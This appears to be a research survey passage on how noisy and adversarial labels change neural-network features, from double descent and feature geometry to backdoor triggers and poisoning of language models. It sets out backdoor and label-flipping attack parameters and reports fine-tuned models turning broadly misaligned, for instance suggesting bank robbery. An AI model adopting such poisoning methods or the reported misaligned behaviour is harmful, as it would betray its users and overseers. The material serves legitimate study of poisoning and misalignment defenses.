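Umar and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits and networks with four convolutional stages on all of CIFAR-10. They varied the width (the number of units per layer) of both kinds of network. Before training, they replaced a chosen share of the training labels with random ones, but left the test labels correct.

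The first comparison was between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. As width increased, the information imbalance between the networks' hidden features fell, rose and then fell towards zero. Test error followed a similar curve, known as double descent, with its peak near the width at which a network can just fit all its training labels. The widest networks had nearly the same neighbour relations whatever the noise level, although their test error was still higher when the labels were noisier.

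In the smallest networks, features learned from noisy labels were slightly more informative than those learned from clean ones, perhaps because the noise limits overfitting. In networks with more parameters than training examples, clean labels gave more informative features. In the widest networks this difference almost disappeared, and examples that were neighbours in one set of features were usually neighbours in the other.

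The damage appeared one step later, in the ten class scores that go into the softmax. With clean labels, inputs that were neighbours in the hidden layer were mostly neighbours in the scores too. With noisy labels, the information imbalance from hidden features to scores stayed clearly above zero even in very wide networks, and it tended to be higher in networks with a higher test loss.

The last layer can create such differences because it multiplies the features by weights. If two photographs differ by 0.01 in one feature, a weight of 500 turns this into a score difference of 5. A wide hidden layer contains many small differences, and the last layer can use them to fit individual wrong labels even while the photographs stay close together in the hidden layer.

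### Random labels and random features

A very wide layer with random, untrained weights already supports accurate classification if the next layer is trained well. Umar and colleagues suggest that the hidden layers of their widest networks resemble such random features. These layers' robustness to noise could therefore come partly from how little training needs to change them, so finding them nearly unchanged doesn't necessarily mean that the network learned good features despite the noise.

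Umar and colleagues compared random features with the features learned by MNIST networks, some trained on clean labels and others on completely random labels. The networks had about 5, 20 or 30 parameters per training example, and the researchers increased the number of examples and parameters together by up to ten times. Clean-label features and random features predicted each other about equally well at every ratio and size. At 20 and 30 parameters per example, the random-label features became less informative than the random features as the networks grew.

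In a second test, Umar and colleagues trained a new classifier on each set of frozen features, this time using the correct labels. The random, untrained features gave better test accuracy than the features learned from random labels. The gap shrank as the number of parameters per example increased, but didn't disappear.

### How both findings can hold

Nguyen and colleagues found that wrong labels spread the test clusters, and Umar and colleagues found that they barely change neighbour relations in wide networks. Both findings can hold for the same network. Suppose every test example moves directly away from its class mean to three times its original distance, while the means stay fixed. NC1 becomes nine times as large. But if the classes still lie far apart, every example keeps its nearest neighbour, and the information imbalance between the old and new features is zero.

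The two studies also measure different examples: the first measures memorisation of mislabelled training images, and the second uses test images. A network could move each mislabelled training image far from its true class and still keep most test images beside their old neighbours.

The networks also differ in width. In the main experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the last feature layer has only two numbers, so a mislabelled image has to cross to the other class within that layer before a linear classifier can fit its label. The convolutional network that Umar and colleagues trained with a width parameter of 100 has 800 channels in its last stage, so its last layer has much more room to fit exceptions. But width can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar trend with a larger feature layer.

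Network depth may also affect how wrong labels change learned features. Most of the theory and experiments on wide networks involve few layers, while a deep network has many hidden layers that can adapt to the wrong labels before the last one does. Neither study varied depth while holding other factors fixed.

### Mislabelled examples in standard networks

Experiments on more standard networks show that hidden layers do learn features that reflect wrong labels. In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, Fan and Li (2026) trained ResNet-18 with random wrong labels and measured features after each of its four groups of layers. They checked whether each mislabelled training image's features were closer to the mean of its labelled class than to the mean of its true class. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, 29.0% of these images were closer to their labelled class after the first group, and 99.7% were after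 the fourth. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 28.3% and 98.9%.

One of these means is calculated from images grouped by supplied label, and the other from images grouped by true label. At 50% noise, the images of one true class are scattered over many supplied classes, which pulls their mean towards the centre and makes the supplied class more likely to appear closer. But this alone can't explain such a large contrast between early and late layers.

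Class separation also fell across the network as noise increased. The table shows averages over the four groups of layers. Separation is the spread between class means divided by the spread within classes, so it falls as NC1 rises. Similarity is the linear CKA between the features and those of a network trained on clean labels, which is 1 when the two sets of features differ at most by rotation and overall scale.

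| Random wrong labels | CIFAR-10 separation | CIFAR-10 similarity | CIFAR-100 separation | CIFAR-100 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.385 | 0.698 |
| 50% | 0.434 | 0.654 | 0.331 | 0.634 |
| 80% | 0.288 | 0.528 | 0.283 | 0.503 |

On CIFAR-10, separation halved as noise rose from 20% to 80%, which is consistent with the spreading clusters in the two-class experiments. The fall in CKA similarity is compatible with Umar and colleagues' results, because CKA depends on the whole arrangement of the features, including large distances, while information imbalance uses only nearest neighbours.

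MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, behaved differently on CIFAR-10. At 50% noise, only 20.9% of mislabelled images were closer to their supplied class in the last group of layers, compared with 82.6% on CIFAR-100. Fan and Li also tried to locate the damage by copying layers from a ResNet-18 trained on clean labels into one trained on noisy labels. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 44 to 49 points whichever layers they replaced. This test is hard to interpret because the layers of two separately trained networks don't fit together.

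Pretraining doesn't prevent the shift. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on noisy CIFAR-10 labels for 40 epochs. At several points they measured the share of training images whose ten nearest neighbours mostly had a different label. With 20.3% of labels wrong, this share fell from 22.3% after two epochs to 8.8% after 40. With human labelling errors on 39.4% of images, it fell from 45.0% to 9.0%. Early in training, a mislabelled dog was still among correctly labelled dogs, but by the end the network had moved most mislabelled images close to images that shared their wrong labels.

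### Replacing only the last layer

If the damage is mainly in the last layer, a new last layer trained on correct labels should restore most of the lost accuracy. Fan and Li fitted a new linear classifier to the frozen features after each group of layers. Averaged over the four groups, its accuracy fell from 72.4% at 20% noise to 60.0% at 80% noise on CIFAR-10, and from 42.8% to 28.5% on CIFAR-100. The features had lost useful information but still held much of it, even with 80% of the labels wrong. The averages include early layers, whose features are less useful for classification even without noise, so these figures don't show how much information the last hidden layer lost.

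In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show how much the result can depend on the network and the noise. They froze trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to features from layers near the end, using correct labels for 10% of the data. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The last column uses features from a network trained with DivideMix, which treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled.

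| Noise | Ordinary training | DivideMix | DivideMix features, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, 50% | 40.2% | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| Random labels, 80% | 11.5% | 59.6% | 60.9% |
| Next-index, 40% | 45.2% | 55.2% | 74.8% |
| Next-index, 80% | 7.4% | 0.2% | 76.1% |

In the last row, nearly all the damage is in the last layer. When 80% of each class has the label of the next class, the network learns to give almost every image the next class's label, and its accuracy drops to 0.2%. But it still groups images of the same true class together, so a new classifier mostly has to match each group to its correct label. Accuracy recovers less fully from random labels at the same rate, which suggests that they damaged the features more. With random labels, the new classifier also added little to DivideMix's accuracy, probably because DivideMix had already avoided most of the last-layer damage.

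Fully connected networks, which don't process images in local patches as convolutional networks do, gave much worse results. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels, a four-layer network reached 62.2% accuracy with DivideMix, but a new classifier trained on its features reached 38.6%. Even after ordinary training, the features of these networks were sometimes less useful than the networks' own predictions.

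Wrong labels can also teach a network features for the wrong task. Li, Zhang and colleagues placed a pink pixel in every CIFAR-10 image and made its position the correct label. The wrong labels named the object in the photograph, so unlike random labels, they followed a pattern. With 75% of labels wrong, a new classifier trained on a convolutional network's features reached 15.0% accuracy, close to guessing, while one trained on a fully connected network's features reached 100%. Convolutional networks learn to recognise objects more easily than pixel positions, so this one had learned the pattern in the wrong labels instead of the pattern in the correct ones.

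Useful features can survive random labels partly because of the order in which networks learn. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network on inputs that combine a signal related to the true label with unrelated noise. The network first learns the signal from the correctly labelled examples, without fitting the mislabelled ones. It fits the wrong labels later, by memorising the noise in those inputs. Features that the network learned in the first stage may therefore remain available after accuracy has fallen.

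*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) supports this for deeper networks, reporting that hidden layers keep a substantial ability to classify new examples after the network's own accuracy has dropped. How much of this ability researchers detect depends on the classifier they fit to the features. Under heavy noise, one of the study's two kinds of classifier overtook the other on the later layers of ResNet-18 during training. A poor result with a single classifier therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone.

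The labels used to train the new classifier also matter. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) trains new classifiers on intermediate features and tests them on a kind of image absent from training. Accuracy was 83.2% when these classifiers learned from the noisy labels and 85.2% when the method treated suspicious examples as unlabelled. A developer who replaces the last layer but reuses the poisoned labels may therefore bring back some of the damage.

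The opposite experiment exposes only the last layer to wrong labels. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) freezes a pretrained network, corrupts the labels and trains a linear classifier on the network's features. Any accuracy lost to the wrong labels must therefore come from the last layer. Comparing this drop in accuracy with the drop from training the whole network on the same wrong labels would help separate damage to the features from damage to the last layer.

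A network can retain memorised wrong labels even after one of its layers is reset and retrained. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, reset a single layer of a trained network, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled examples only. In many cases the network again gave the mislabelled examples their wrong labels, although those examples were not used in the retraining. The other layers must already have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

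None of these experiments directly tests Umar and colleagues' claim about moderate noise. Umar and colleagues fitted new classifiers only to features learned from completely random labels, and the other studies used different networks or methods designed to resist noise. A direct test would be to train their wide networks on, say, 20% wrong labels, fit a new last layer on correct labels, and compare the accuracy with that of a network trained only on correct labels.

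## How the chosen wrong class changes feature geometry

Random wrong labels push the examples of a class slightly towards every other class. Giving them all the same wrong label pushes them towards a single class, which could bring some class means much closer together than others. Few researchers have measured this effect, so it helps to first work out what we would expect from the labels alone.

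### The average label of each class

The following calculation is an illustration for a network that cannot yet tell flipped examples from clean ones. Suppose the network gives every image of true class $i$ the same probabilities $p$. Its average loss on that class is

$$-\sum_j T_{ij}\log p_j,$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the share of the class's examples with label $j$. This is the loss for a single example whose soft label is row $i$ of the noise transition matrix. That row is the class's average label, and the loss is lowest when $p$ equals it. If two classes have similar average labels, the network should therefore give them similar outputs, and it can do so by giving them similar features.

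An attacker who flips 30% of the labels in each of ten classes might swap dog with cat. The average label for dogs is then 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, and for cats it is the reverse. These averages differ by 0.4 in two positions, so they are $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.4^2}\approx0.57$ apart. With clean labels, the average labels of any two classes are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart.

| Rule | Classes compared | Distance between average labels | Number of pairs |
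|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | Any two | 1.41 | 45 |
| Uniformly random | Any two | 0.94 | 45 |
| Pair swaps | Swapped with each other | 0.57 | 5 |
| Pair swaps | All others | 1.08 | 40 |
| Next-index | Adjacent in the numbering | 0.86 | 10 |
| Next-index | All others | 1.08 | 35 |

Uniform flips shrink the whole arrangement by a third but keep it evenly spaced. Their average labels have the same form as the label-smoothing targets in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024), $(1-\delta)e_k+\delta\mathbf{1}/C$, with $\delta=1/3$. Pair swaps and the next-index rule keep most classes farther apart than uniform flips do, but bring a few pairs closer together. Both have a mean squared distance of 1.07, compared with 0.89 for uniform flips.

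*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations* (2021) derives a similar contrast for error rates. Under uniform flips, the error rate on the noisy labels equals the true error rate times $1-\eta C/(C-1)$, the same factor that shrinks the distances, plus a constant. As long as this factor is positive, the classifier with the fewest true errors also has the fewest errors on the noisy labels. The next-index rule adds a term that lowers the error rate on the noisy labels when the classifier predicts the next class.

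The rules differ more at higher flip rates. At 50%, the average labels of two swapped classes are identical, but under the next-index rule adjacent classes are still 0.71 apart. At 80%, the next-index distances grow to 1.02 for adjacent classes and 1.17 for other pairs, whereas random flips leave only 0.27 between any two of 100 classes. This fits the earlier CIFAR-100 result in which a new last layer recovered more accuracy after 80% next-index flips than after random flips at the same rate.

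Many attacks relabel only one class. If an attack relabels 30% of dogs as "cat" and changes nothing else, the distance from dog to cat falls to 0.99, and the distance from dog to any other class falls to 1.26. All the other distances stay at 1.41.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the images look like. Swapping dogs with cats gives the same distances as swapping trucks with deer, so any effect of similarity must come from how the network maps images to features.

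### When the averages stop applying

Research on language models supports the idea that shared labels bring features together. In the training data, a phrase such as "San Francisco is famous for its" can be followed by several words, which together form a soft label. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes how, in theory, the matrix of these soft labels determines the arrangement of the features.

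The theory makes a different prediction when every input has only one label. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) trained small transformers on 800 artificial inputs, each with its own identification number. Each of the eight labels combined a colour and a shape, such as "red circle". After 30 epochs, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar features, even though nothing in the labels indicated that "red circle" and "red square" were related. By epoch 10,000, the largest model's features had moved towards the evenly spaced arrangement of neural collapse.

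A poisoned photograph also usually keeps the same label throughout training. Once the network can distinguish individual photographs, it can fit each label separately instead of predicting the class average. The averages therefore describe early training better than they describe a network that has memorised its labels.

### Measuring loops in feature space

In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong labels change the shape of the features using persistent homology, which tracks loops in a cloud of points. The method gradually raises a distance threshold, joining any two points closer than the threshold and filling in every triangle whose three sides are joined. A loop appears when joined points surround a gap, and disappears when triangles fill it.

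For example, place four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. At a threshold of 1, the four sides join up and form a loop. At 1.41, the diagonals join too, and the resulting triangles fill the square. The loop has persisted for 0.41. Total persistence adds up these lifetimes,

$$\Phi=\sum_{\text{loops}}(d-b),$$

where a loop appears at threshold $b$ and disappears at $d$. In their main analyses, Sun, Mo and colleagues ignored loops that lasted less than 1% as long as the longest one.

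They first compared correctly and incorrectly labelled images in the same network. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after redrawing 25% or 50% of the labels at random. The draw included the correct class, so about 22.5% or 45% of labels were wrong. They took equal numbers of clean and mislabelled images from a fixed set of 4,000 training images and computed persistence on 300 from each group. They found no difference at epoch 10, but by epoch 50 the mislabelled images had more persistent loops. The table shows the ratio of mislabelled to clean, using medians over eight training runs.

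| Measure at epoch 50 | 25% of labels redrawn | 50% of labels redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Total loop persistence | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| Loop persistence relative to that of connected clusters | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Loop persistence relative to the largest distance | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| Number of loops | 1.24 | 1.36 |

At this stage, the networks still predicted the original class for 71–79% of the mislabelled images and the wrong label for only 7–11%, so the features had changed before most of the predictions did. In Fan and Li's experiment, by contrast, almost all mislabelled images had moved closer to their wrong class by the last layers, probably because that network had memorised many more of its labels.

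The extra persistence could come from differences in how widely, and in which directions, the features spread, rather than from unusual loops. Sun, Mo and colleagues compared each group with artificial points drawn from normal distributions with the same class means and spreads. Relative to these points, the two groups did not differ detectably. The groups were the same size but did not have exactly the same mix of classes.

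A smaller experiment also gives little reason to think that mislabelled examples form the loops. In two artificial clusters of points, flipping labels near the boundary tended to raise total persistence, but across 20 runs the longest loop passed through flipped points no more often than expected by chance.

### Near and far class pairs

Sun, Mo and colleagues ran the most direct test of similarity. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs in two ways, using only the distances between class means in networks trained on clean labels. The paired classes were 3.32 apart on average in the "near" division and 4.94 apart in the "far" division. The team then corrupted labels within the pairs and trained ten networks for each division.

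At epoch 50, total persistence was 1.445 times as large with far pairs as with near pairs. It was larger with far pairs in all ten runs, which was the direction Sun, Mo and colleagues had specified in advance. If the flips go both ways within each pair, the average labels are equally far apart with near and far pairs, so the labels alone can't explain the difference. Far pairs may distort the features more because they require the network to give similar outputs to images that it would otherwise place far apart.

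Feature size is another possible explanation. If a network doubles every feature value, the shape of the cloud stays the same but every loop persists twice as long. The loop in the square above would persist for 0.83 instead of 0.41. The 1.445 figure comes from raw features, so a cloud with the same shape but 44.5% larger would produce the same result.

An earlier version of the pair experiment gave a less stable result. It compared two sets of overlapping pairs, and the researchers had chosen one set partly for its high persistence. That set had 15.9% more persistence than the other at epoch 10 but 5.0% less at epoch 50. It included both similar classes, such as cat and dog, and dissimilar ones, such as horse and truck, so the comparison provides little evidence about distance.

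Sun, Mo and colleagues looked at many more pairs of classes in networks trained with random labels. For each pair, they measured persistence after training with 50% of labels redrawn, divided it by persistence after clean training, and checked whether this ratio was higher for classes that were further apart. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 would mean the ratio always rises with distance.

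| Dataset and network | Pairs | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45 | -0.471 | 0.823 | 0.867 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 45 | 0.104 | 0.664 | 0.614 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60 | -0.172 | -0.119 | 0.413 |

By epoch 50, all three correlations were positive, though the one for CIFAR-100 was much weaker. They show that distant class pairs respond more strongly to the same random noise, but they don't test the choice of wrong class, because random relabelling spreads the wrong labels over all classes. Each class also belongs to nine of the 45 CIFAR-10 pairs, so these pairs provide less evidence than 45 independent measurements would.

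### Random flips compared with similar-class flips

Another experiment compared random relabelling with the usual similar-class list for CIFAR-10, which relabels trucks as automobiles and cats as dogs. In all eight runs, random labels gave lower raw persistence at epochs 10 and 25 but higher raw persistence at epoch 50. When Sun, Mo and colleagues measured only the angles between feature vectors, random labels gave higher persistence at all three epochs in nearly every run, and about 2.8 times as high by epoch 50. The random-label networks had shorter feature vectors throughout, which helps explain why the two measures disagreed at epochs 10 and 25.

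The similar-class and random conditions had different noise rates, so the difference in persistence could come from the choice of wrong classes, the number of wrong labels, or both. The similar-class list changes labels in only five of the ten classes, so nominal rates of 10%, 20% and 40% meant that 5%, 10% and 20% of all labels were wrong. The random condition changed about 9%, 18% and 36%, or 1.8 times as many. The researchers had meant the random condition to relabel ambiguous images, but they computed the ambiguity scores in shuffled order and then matched them to the wrong images.

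A separate test with a small vision transformer, which had the opposite imbalance, compared the next-index rule at rates of 20% and 40% with a rule that relabelled images according to their pixel distance from the class average. The pixel-based rule changed only 13.4% and 26.7% of labels because it sometimes redrew the correct class. Persistence was similar under the two rules at epoch 10. By epoch 50, persistence under the pixel-based rule was 1.18 times that under the next-index rule at the lower rate and 1.48 times at the higher rate, despite fewer changed labels. The test still doesn't isolate the effect of which wrong class was chosen, because the rules also relabelled different images.

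### Trigger images move towards the target class

Backdoor attacks provide the clearest evidence that mislabelled examples move towards their supplied class. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) added a small trigger to 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, relabelled them as airplanes, and measured features just before the last layer. Adding the trigger to images from the other nine classes reduced the distance between their class means and the airplane mean from 5.1–6.2 to 1.1–1.8. For comparison, a typical clean airplane image was about 2.2 from the airplane mean.

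A class's original distance from airplane made little difference to where its triggered images ended up. Birds started closest, at 5.1, and frogs furthest, at 6.2, but with the trigger they were 1.1 and 1.2 from the airplane mean. Airplanes with the trigger moved 1.9 away from that mean. The trigger therefore seems to send images of every class to a compact region near, but not exactly at, the centre of the ordinary airplanes.

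Granziol attributes the movement to neural collapse, which would gather all images with the same label at one point, including mislabeled ones. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) found that backdoored networks collapse no more fully than clean ones, and often less. The decision boundary may move too. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports that backdoor training tends to pull the target class's boundary closer to images of the other classes, so a smaller change in their features is enough to cross it.

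A backdoor can succeed without moving images closer to the target class. In models that match images with text, *InverTune* (2025) found that images with the trigger formed a separate cluster instead. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) reports an attack on age prediction from speech in which the mislabelled recordings formed no visible cluster within the target class.

### Why a trigger is easier to learn than a plain flip

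Suppose an attacker relabels 50 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 dogs as cats, and nothing visible distinguishes them from the 4,950 that keep the correct label. The network can fit the 50 wrong labels only by memorising details of each photograph, and a new photograph of a dog is unlikely to share those details. If the attacker also stamps a small square on the 50 photographs, the network can fit all of them by learning that the square means "cat". It will then also label any new photograph with the square as a cat.

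Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, put this argument into a solvable model. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds, and the attacker shifts a share $\pi$ of one class by a trigger of strength $\alpha$ and gives those examples the other label. A single artificial neuron classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2+c.$$

The first part is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term can act as a trigger detector if the direction $u$ lines up with the trigger. When $\pi$ is small and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, training makes $\beta$ negative and proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. A plain flip has $\alpha=0$, so it creates no detector.

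The table shows the approximate share of source-class images that a poisoned model assigns to the target class, according to their formulas. The clean model classifies the two classes with 93.3% accuracy, and the attacker flips the labels of 1% of the source class. Trigger strength is in units of the data's natural variation in the trigger's direction, and test images carry the same trigger as the poisoned ones.

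| Trigger strength | Linear part only | With the trigger detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain flip) | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14% | 77% |

A plain flip barely raises the error above the clean model's 6.7%. With the detector, an attacker who flips 1/100 as many labels needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong for the same success, compared with 10 times for a linear model. In both cases, the change in clean accuracy is proportional to $\pi^2$, so it is very small when the attacker flips few labels.

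The model assumes the network has already learned the right direction $u$. Seddik and Seddik checked this by training all the parts together, and the learned direction reached 60–95% of the best possible overlap with the trigger. They also found that attacks on ordinary networks worked with weaker triggers when the features could change than when they were frozen.

Deep networks usually learn triggers early as well. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the training loss fell much faster on trigger images than on clean ones in all nine attacks tested. *BackdoorBench* (2024) attributes this partly to the single target class, which makes the gradients from poisoned examples point in similar directions. It also found exceptions with BadNets, an early attack that stamps a patch on images. In those cases, the network learned the poisoned images more slowly, but the attack still succeeded. Without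 a trigger, networks usually fit random wrong labels last.

### Distortion and damage

Persistence and distances between class means measure how the features are arranged, while test accuracy and attack success measure the harm. The arrangement and the harm can change independently. Sun, Mo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several methods and averaged the results over noise levels.

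| Training method | Loop persistence at epoch 50 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 357.0 | 52.5% |
| Label smoothing | 174.0 | 52.8% |
| Strong weight decay | 163.6 | 46.8% |
| Settings adjusted using persistence | 618.6 | 50.1% |

Label smoothing halved persistence but barely changed accuracy, while strong weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, lowered both. Across the runs, the correlation between a network's highest persistence and its final accuracy was only 0.27.

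After ten epochs, noisier labels went with lower persistence in the image classifiers but higher persistence in a text classifier. Averaged across five setups, a simpler measure, the mean length of the feature vectors, explained 93.6% of the variation in the noise rate, compared with 90.8% for raw persistence.

The far pairs in the near-and-far experiment produced more persistent loops, but this result is only about geometry and doesn't show that far pairs would make a better attack. In the federated attacks, relabelling a class as its nearest neighbour worked much better than relabelling it as an average target. A far label may force a larger change in the features than a near label, which may need only a small change to produce the wrong answer.

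Backdoor attacks provide a case where greater separation reduces the harm. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, made the trigger stronger in the training images but kept it fixed in the test images, as when an attacker can use only a small sticker on a real road sign. In their linear model with squared loss, the trigger's influence on the learned weights is approximately

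$$\frac{A\alpha}{B+D\alpha^2},$$

with positive constants $A$, $B$ and $D$. It rises until $\alpha=\sqrt{B/D}$ and then falls. With other common losses the reason is easy to see. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that they soon produce almost no gradient, and the model has little reason to become sensitive to a weaker version. ResNet-18 behaved similarly on airplanes and automobiles with 5% of the training set poisoned. As the training trigger grew stronger, attack success peaked and then declined, while accuracy on clean images rose.

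## Wrong answers in language-model training data

The experiments so far used models with a short, fixed list of classes. A language model produces text, so its training data can be wrong in many more ways. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) note that a "label" here can be a class tag, such as whether a review is positive, or a preference between two answers. When developers train a model to imitate example answers, the answer itself acts as the label.

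### What replaces the class label

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer continues training an existing model on prompts $x$ paired with target answers $y$. The model predicts the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the loss adds up the cross-entropy over the tokens:

$$-\log p(y\mid x)=-\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

An attacker who controls the target text can make it subtly or plainly wrong. For the question "What is the capital of France?", they could write "Marseille" or "bicycle". The model would probably give "bicycle" a much lower probability, so that answer would be harder to teach and would disrupt the model more, as with image classes.

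Models seem to grade wrong answers by how plausible they are. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) asked a model to check wrong answers to 1,929 questions. The model's average stated confidence was 0.31 for plausible answers, 0.12 for clearly wrong ones and 0.06 for answers to a different question. The model was not trained on the wrong answers, so these figures show only its confidence before any such training.

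The labels used in preference training and in training safety classifiers leave the attacker less choice because each has only two possible values. A preference label records which of two answers is better, and a safety label records whether a text is safe or unsafe, so the attacker can choose only which examples to flip. In preference data, some pairs of answers are much more alike than others, so the attacker can still favour near mistakes by flipping pairs of similar answers, or far mistakes by flipping pairs of dissimilar ones.

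### Subtly and obviously wrong advice

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared subtle and obvious errors in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which studies how training on bad answers in one narrow subject can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, a subtly incorrect one and an obviously incorrect one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers, three times per set.

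The obviously incorrect answers often gave cartoonish advice, such as never to see a doctor, while the subtly incorrect ones contained more technical detail. The researchers tested the trained models with 44 prompts on other topics, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

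Training on correct answers caused no broad misalignment, while all the sets of incorrect advice caused similar, substantial amounts. Subtly incorrect answers caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously incorrect ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers. Before fine-tuning, its misalignment rate was 7%, because of a few narrow problems.

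The small advantage of subtle errors could come from the scoring. The researchers counted satirical and absurd responses as incoherent and replaced incoherent responses with new samples. Models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more satirical and absurd responses, so this may have hidden some of the effect of their training. The subtly wrong and obviously wrong training answers also differed in style and detail. The test measured harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts, not whether the models gave an attacker's chosen wrong answer.

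The amount of wrong data needed to cause mild misalignment varied by subject. In sets of 6,000 examples, 25% subtly wrong health advice was enough, but insecure code required 75%. The misalignment was also easy to reverse, as about 120 examples of correct code reduced its rate to 0.1% in a model trained on insecure code.

### Changes inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the wrong answers had changed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a model's features into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers measured which of 2.1 million directions became more active after fine-tuning, then tested the 1,000 that increased most by adding each one to the model's features. Ten of these strongly controlled misalignment.

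The strongest feature activated on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". It became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate directions for sarcasm and satire, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. The models' behaviour partly matched these directions. Those trained on obvious errors were more likely to give absurd answers and to recommend illegal actions.

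With as little as 5% wrong data, the toxic-persona direction became more active while the measured misalignment rate was still 0%. The image experiments also found that features changed before outputs did.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar changes in four open-weight models. Training on misaligned data strengthened directions related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Adding a single direction to an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

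OpenAI's researchers explain this by proposing that the model had already learned about such characters from its original training text. Strengthening one of them makes thousands of wrong answers more likely at once, so the model can lower its loss without memorising each answer. The answers differ, but they are all wrong in a similar way, which gives the model a general pattern to learn, much as a consistent class map does in image attacks.

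### One false answer per fact

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested a more literal kind of consistency. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts. Each fact had a correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, such as 79 and 78 for the atomic number of gold. The texts repeated these answers in the style of news reports, encyclopaedia entries, forum posts and other writing.

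The table shows how often the trained models gave the planted wrong answer. The last column shows the correct answer's average score minus the wrong answer's in the last layers of the 3-billion-parameter model, so a negative number means the wrong answer scored higher on average.

| Texts with the wrong answer | Planted wrong answers given | Score difference near the output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
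| 50% | 27–33% | -1.5 |
| 90% | Over 55% | -4.5 |
| 100% | Over 55% | -7.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the figure as over 55% for poisoning rates from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results reach that level only at rates of 90% and above. About 25–35% of responses matched neither answer at every rate, so training on more false texts mainly replaced correct answers with the planted ones.

At 50%, correct and wrong texts were equally common, so by the majority argument the models should give correct and wrong answers equally often. They gave the correct answer somewhat more often, perhaps because their original training still made it more likely. These poisoning rates apply only to a small collection of texts about the chosen facts, and the same false texts would be a tiny fraction of a normal training corpus.

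### Where the false answers appear

Churina and colleagues tracked the answers through the network by applying the model's output layer to the features at each earlier layer and checking which answer scored higher. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the shift towards the wrong answer was concentrated in layers 25–36 at poisoning rates of 50% and above, though at 50% it was weaker and mostly limited to the last few layers.

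They also replaced the poisoned model's features at one layer with those of a clean model. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and replacing late layers worked best. However, late replacements leave fewer poisoned layers to undo the repair, so they would work better even if the damage were spread throughout the network.

A third measurement, the overall similarity between clean and poisoned features, dropped in the earliest layers as well as the last ones. In the smallest model, some of the attention heads (parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens) that most influenced the answer were also in early layers. The preferred answer changes in the late layers of the 3-billion-parameter model, but the training may have altered other parts of the network too.

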